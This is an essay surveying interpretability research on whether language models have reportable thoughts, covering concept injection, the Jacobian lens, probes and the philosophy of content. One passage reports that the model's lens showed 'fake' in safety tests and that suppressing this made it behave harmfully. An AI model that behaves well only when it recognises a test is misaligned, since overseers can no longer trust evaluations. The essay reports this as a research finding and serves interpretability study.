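Probes are hard to use for thought logging because researchers must train one for each proposition they want to detect and must already know when that proposition is true. Chalmers describes a partial solution from 2024, in which one probe picks out names in a text, another picks out countries, and a third detects which name the model has linked to which country. Together they can identify a proposition that nobody specified in advance, such as "Greg lives in Italy". So far this works in small artificial worlds, where researchers know all the facts.

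Causal tracing is a method for finding where a network stores a particular fact. Researchers disrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the network no longer outputs "Paris", then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers bring the answer back. When they edited one of those layers so that the network output "Rome" instead, it also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Although this advice suggests a change of belief, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "The Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method does not seem to reveal a robust representation of the proposition. The mechanistic edits that Slocum and colleagues tried rarely affected related tasks, which also supports his conclusion.

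Sparse autoencoders let researchers study a model without deciding beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the model's activations using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself interpreted them. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

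These features mostly correspond to concepts, not propositions, so a list of them would not be a log of thoughts. Written reasoning comes in whole sentences and sometimes includes goals and probabilities, but Chalmers notes that it often misdescribes the process behind an answer and leaves out important steps.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Researchers usually start with an internal state and try to work out what it represents. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researchers instead inserted a state associated with a known concept and tested whether the model could report it. They call this concept injection. For a word such as "bread", it works as follows:

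1. Ask the model to talk about bread and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract its average activations for other words. The result is a vector, or list of numbers, for what is distinctive about "bread".
3. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. Add the vector to the activations in one layer while the model processes the question and answers.

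The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer from its own words that something was making it talk about bread. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary versions of the models never claimed to detect a thought.

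Several controls tested simpler explanations. The vectors might just make the model more likely to answer "yes", so the researchers injected them while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". It did not answer "yes" more often. The vectors might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and it could do so by claiming to have detected a thought about bread. The researchers changed the prompt to let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still reported injected thoughts in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only nine in 100.

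The result depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual and did not explain the experiment, it answered "yes" 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. But only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised what was happening.

Another experiment concerned intentions. The researchers showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called the word an accident. If the researchers inserted the "bread" vector into its activations from before the reply, it more often claimed that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Inserting the vector after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier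 internal state as well as the text of the conversation. But the model was also easy to mislead, since it claimed an intention that the researchers had planted.

The paper sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report must be accurate, must depend causally on the state it describes, and must not be an inference from the model's own output. The model must also represent the state as a thought of its own before reporting it, so that the report reflects more than a tendency to say a word. The researchers have only indirect evidence for this last condition. They warn that the model may invent further remarks, such as that a thought seems "overly intense", and that a vector may carry meanings other than the intended word. They think the simplest explanation is a set of narrow mechanisms, perhaps including one that responds to unusual activations, rather than a general ability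 to observe thoughts.

A success rate of 20% is still useful because false alarms were so rare. There were none in 100 trials, so their true rate is probably below 3%, which makes a correct report at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. Silence is much less informative, since the model failed to give a correct report in about 80% of the trials with an injection. An observer in similar conditions could give some weight to a report of a thought, but should conclude very little from the absence of one.

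### Why it helps to know the cause

Keeling and Street worried that a model might describe states it does not have because it has learned to write as people do. Concept injection partly answers this worry. The prompt is the same in every trial and only the injected vector differs, so a general habit of imitating people cannot explain why the model names bread when researchers inject "bread" and lightning when they inject "lightning". Because the researchers caused the state themselves, they can check whether the report varies with it.

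When an ordinary chatbot writes "I was thinking about your kettle", nobody can compare the report with an internal state of known origin. The experiments show that some reports by some models depend on their internal states, but they do not show that this report does.

The experiments also support only a modest attribution. Bread is a concept rather than a proposition, so a model's correct report of it does not show that the model believes, wants or supposes anything about bread. The researchers suggest injecting representations of whole propositions in future work. Even a successful experiment would still have to distinguish a model that believes the proposition from one that merely entertains it.

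### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model is in a position to report. They developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, now or later in the text. For each layer they computed

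J = average of ∂h_final(*t*′) / ∂h(*t*), for *t*′ at or after *t*

Here h(*t*) is the vector of activations at that layer when the model processes token *t*, and h_final(*t*′) is the last-layer vector at token *t*′, from which the model computes next-token probabilities. The average is over 1,000 prompts, to remove effects peculiar to any one of them. Combined with the model's last step, J gives a direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary. An activation that points strongly in the "orange" direction tends, across contexts, to make the model output "orange" at some point.

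When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". Replacing the "Soccer" component with an equally strong "Rugby" component made the model answer "Rugby". The lens also showed words the model was not about to say. The model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. At one point in the sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word was in the text it wrote.

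The researchers then tested whether these word directions matter more for reports than the rest of a concept's representation. They made concept vectors in much the same way as in the injection experiments and split each into a part they could build from a few word directions and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They swapped one concept for another and counted a success if the new concept was among the model's five most probable answers.

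| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pure word directions | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector built from word directions | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Preventing the rest of a concept's representation from changing the relevant word directions in later layers eliminated its small effect. What a model can report about a concept therefore seems to depend on a small part of its representation of that concept.

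They also repeated the injected-thought test, and the model named the injected concept in most trials. But they had started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the result measures whether it can name the concept, not whether it can notice an injected thought. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 20%.

The most useful finding for attributing thoughts to a model may be that it can use information without being ready to report it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage about past events. When they asked it to predict the next word, it continued in the past tense, but "past" was not among the leading words in the lens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The model used information about tense in both cases, but only the question about time put the label in a form the model could report. An observer who relied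 on what the model was ready to report would have missed some of what it represented.

The lens may also help to distinguish belief from role-play. When the model played a character other than Claude, words such as "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens but not in the reply. If "fictional" appeared while a chatbot wrote "The kettle is still hot", that would be some reason to think it was continuing a story. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake", and suppressing such representations could make the model behave harmfully when it had not done so before. This suggests that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. But a single word does not specify what the model takes to be fake or fictional, so researchers still have to infer the proposition from the context.

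Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is approximate and, in its basic form, covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. They named their finding after the global workspace theory of consciousness, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. According to that theory, information becomes consciously accessible when many processes in the brain can use it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that the research was still changing while they wrote their commentary, partly in response to questions they had raised.

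### When knowledge of the mechanism makes history redundant

If researchers fully understood how a model worked, they would no longer need its training history to judge what it could do. Philosophers and statisticians describe this relation as screening off. Let A be the claim that a model has some ability, M a full description of its present mechanism, and H its history. The mechanism screens off the history from the ability if

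P(A | M, H) = P(A | M)

Once we know M, learning H does not change the probability of A. For example, whether a cloth on a stick can wipe up a spill depends on its structure and how someone uses it. If we know both, learning why someone made it doesn't help us predict whether it will work.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a clearer example from research on a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Early in training, the network memorised particular sums. Later it switched to a general method, which in essence places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding them gives 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2.

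Suppose an examiner asks the network for 9 + 5 and then learns that this sum was in its training data. If she knows only its answer, this should make her doubt that it can add. But if she has traced the calculation and seen the network add angles, she knows that it did not retrieve the answer from memory, so the discovery no longer matters. The same would hold for the false-belief story about Sam's popcorn if researchers could show that a model worked out its answer from what Sam had seen.

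Researchers can't yet identify the internal mechanisms behind most of what large models do. Grzankowski notes that the most complete analyses he knew of in early 2024 were of a version of GPT-2 with about 117 million parameters, while some estimates put GPT-4 at 1.7 trillion. As long as a model's mechanisms are only partly known, its history remains useful evidence about the rest. For example, if a test question was in the training data, researchers have a reason to check whether the model is retrieving a memorised answer.

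### What a state is about may still depend on the past

Screening off works for ability because what a system can do now depends on its present state. The content of its states may also depend on its history. On a theory such as Dretske's or Millikan's, the states of the trained model file and its chance duplicate differ in content, even though every probe and intervention would give the same results on both.

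A similar problem arises for models that did not arise by chance. Suppose researchers find a state that becomes active at the name "Hester Quayle" and makes a model write "Peel". They know what the state does, but not whether it is about the mapmaker or a cousin whose work the documents credited to her. They would have to look beyond the activations to find out, whether the answer depends on a chain of speakers or on a set of descriptions.

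Chalmers considers three ways to log thoughts if externalism is true. Interpreters could add facts about the environment to their evidence, though they may not know which facts are relevant. They could log just the narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. Or they could use facts about the environment where they know enough and otherwise replace a word with a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water". In the Quayle example, the log entry might then be "The model judges that the person its sources call Hester Quayle was born in Peel."

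Such an entry would be enough to predict many of the model's answers, but not to check whether the judgement was true, because a biographer would first have to know whose birthplace to look up. An internalist, or someone who thinks content depends only on present use, does not need history here, because on either view a full description of the mechanism could settle what the state represents as well as what the model can do.

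### Why internal findings need behaviour

Researchers have to label the internal states they find, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* warns that they may project their own concepts onto the model. In research on Othello-GPT, classifying squares as black or white gave very different results from classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may also be responding to whether experts widely believe a statement, since truth and expert belief usually coincide.

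Researchers trained a probe for truth on affirmative statements, and others found that it did not work on negated ones. Later work found two relevant directions in the model's activations, one that tracks truth generally and one that also depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negative. A probe's success on the statements its makers chose is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth in general, and even weaker evidence that it has beliefs.

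The paper's main objection is that probes cannot distinguish believing a proposition from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A father may treat a kettle as hot whenever his daughter is in the kitchen, even if he thinks it has probably cooled. A state representing the kettle as hot could guide his actions whether he believes it is hot or only accepts it. To find out which, we could change the stakes by sending his daughter outside, or change his evidence by letting him touch the metal. A belief should respond to the evidence but not to the stakes, while acceptance may change with the stakes alone. Researchers could run the same test on a chatbot by varying who is near the kettle and how long ago it boiled.

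The paper uses a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody who examined only an ostrich feather would discover flight, or even that feathers might be useful for flying. Biologists must observe birds flying before they can ask what a feather contributes. The paper argues that researchers must likewise observe how a model behaves in varied circumstances before they can tell what an internal state does.

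This is a good reason to combine internal and behavioural evidence, but not to give up internal evidence. Researchers can read a model's activations while they change the evidence and the stakes, and see whether the same state responds to both. These methods already depend partly on behaviour. Anthropic's researchers made their concept vectors from a model's responses to prompts about particular words, and the Jacobian lens identifies states by what they tend to make a model say. Davidson was therefore right that knowing a program does not by itself reveal what its symbols stand for, but an interpreter who knows the program can also observe how it behaves when it runs.

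Behaviour alone can sometimes expose a mistaken attribution. Grzankowski recalls Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Investigators fitted him with blinkers, changed the questioner and varied whether that person knew the answer. They discovered, without examining his brain, that Hans was responding to people's unintended cues.

In another of Grzankowski's examples, two models that assess mortgage applications both reject every Hispanic applicant. One represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. The other responds to an irrelevant property that, by an extraordinary coincidence, belongs to exactly the same people. An auditor could not distinguish the models by their past decisions. She could invent applicants who have the property but are not Hispanic and see which model rejects them, but she would first have to know about the property,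 and she would most likely discover it by looking inside the second model.
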